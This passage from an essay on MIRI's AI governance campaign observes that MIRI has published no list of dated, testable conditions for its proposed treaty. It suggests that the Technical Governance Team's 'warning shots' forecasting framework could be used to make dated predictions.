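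MIRI does not seem to have published a list like this. Yudkowsky came closest in 2022, before he supported a treaty, when he challenged optimists to win a ban on gain-of-function research first. The 2025 appeal doesn't mention that test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective, but their abstract doesn't specify how large an advance would be too much for the agreement to handle.

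MIRI's Technical Governance Team has started on part of the problem. An August 4, 2026 post on its *MIRI TGT Blog* describes a framework for predicting whether "warning shots" (alarming but survivable incidents) will move society to act. If MIRI used the framework to publish dated predictions, it could do for the campaign what Garrabrant's yearly forecasts did for the research. MIRI could easily begin with the accord's deadlines of December 31 and January 31.
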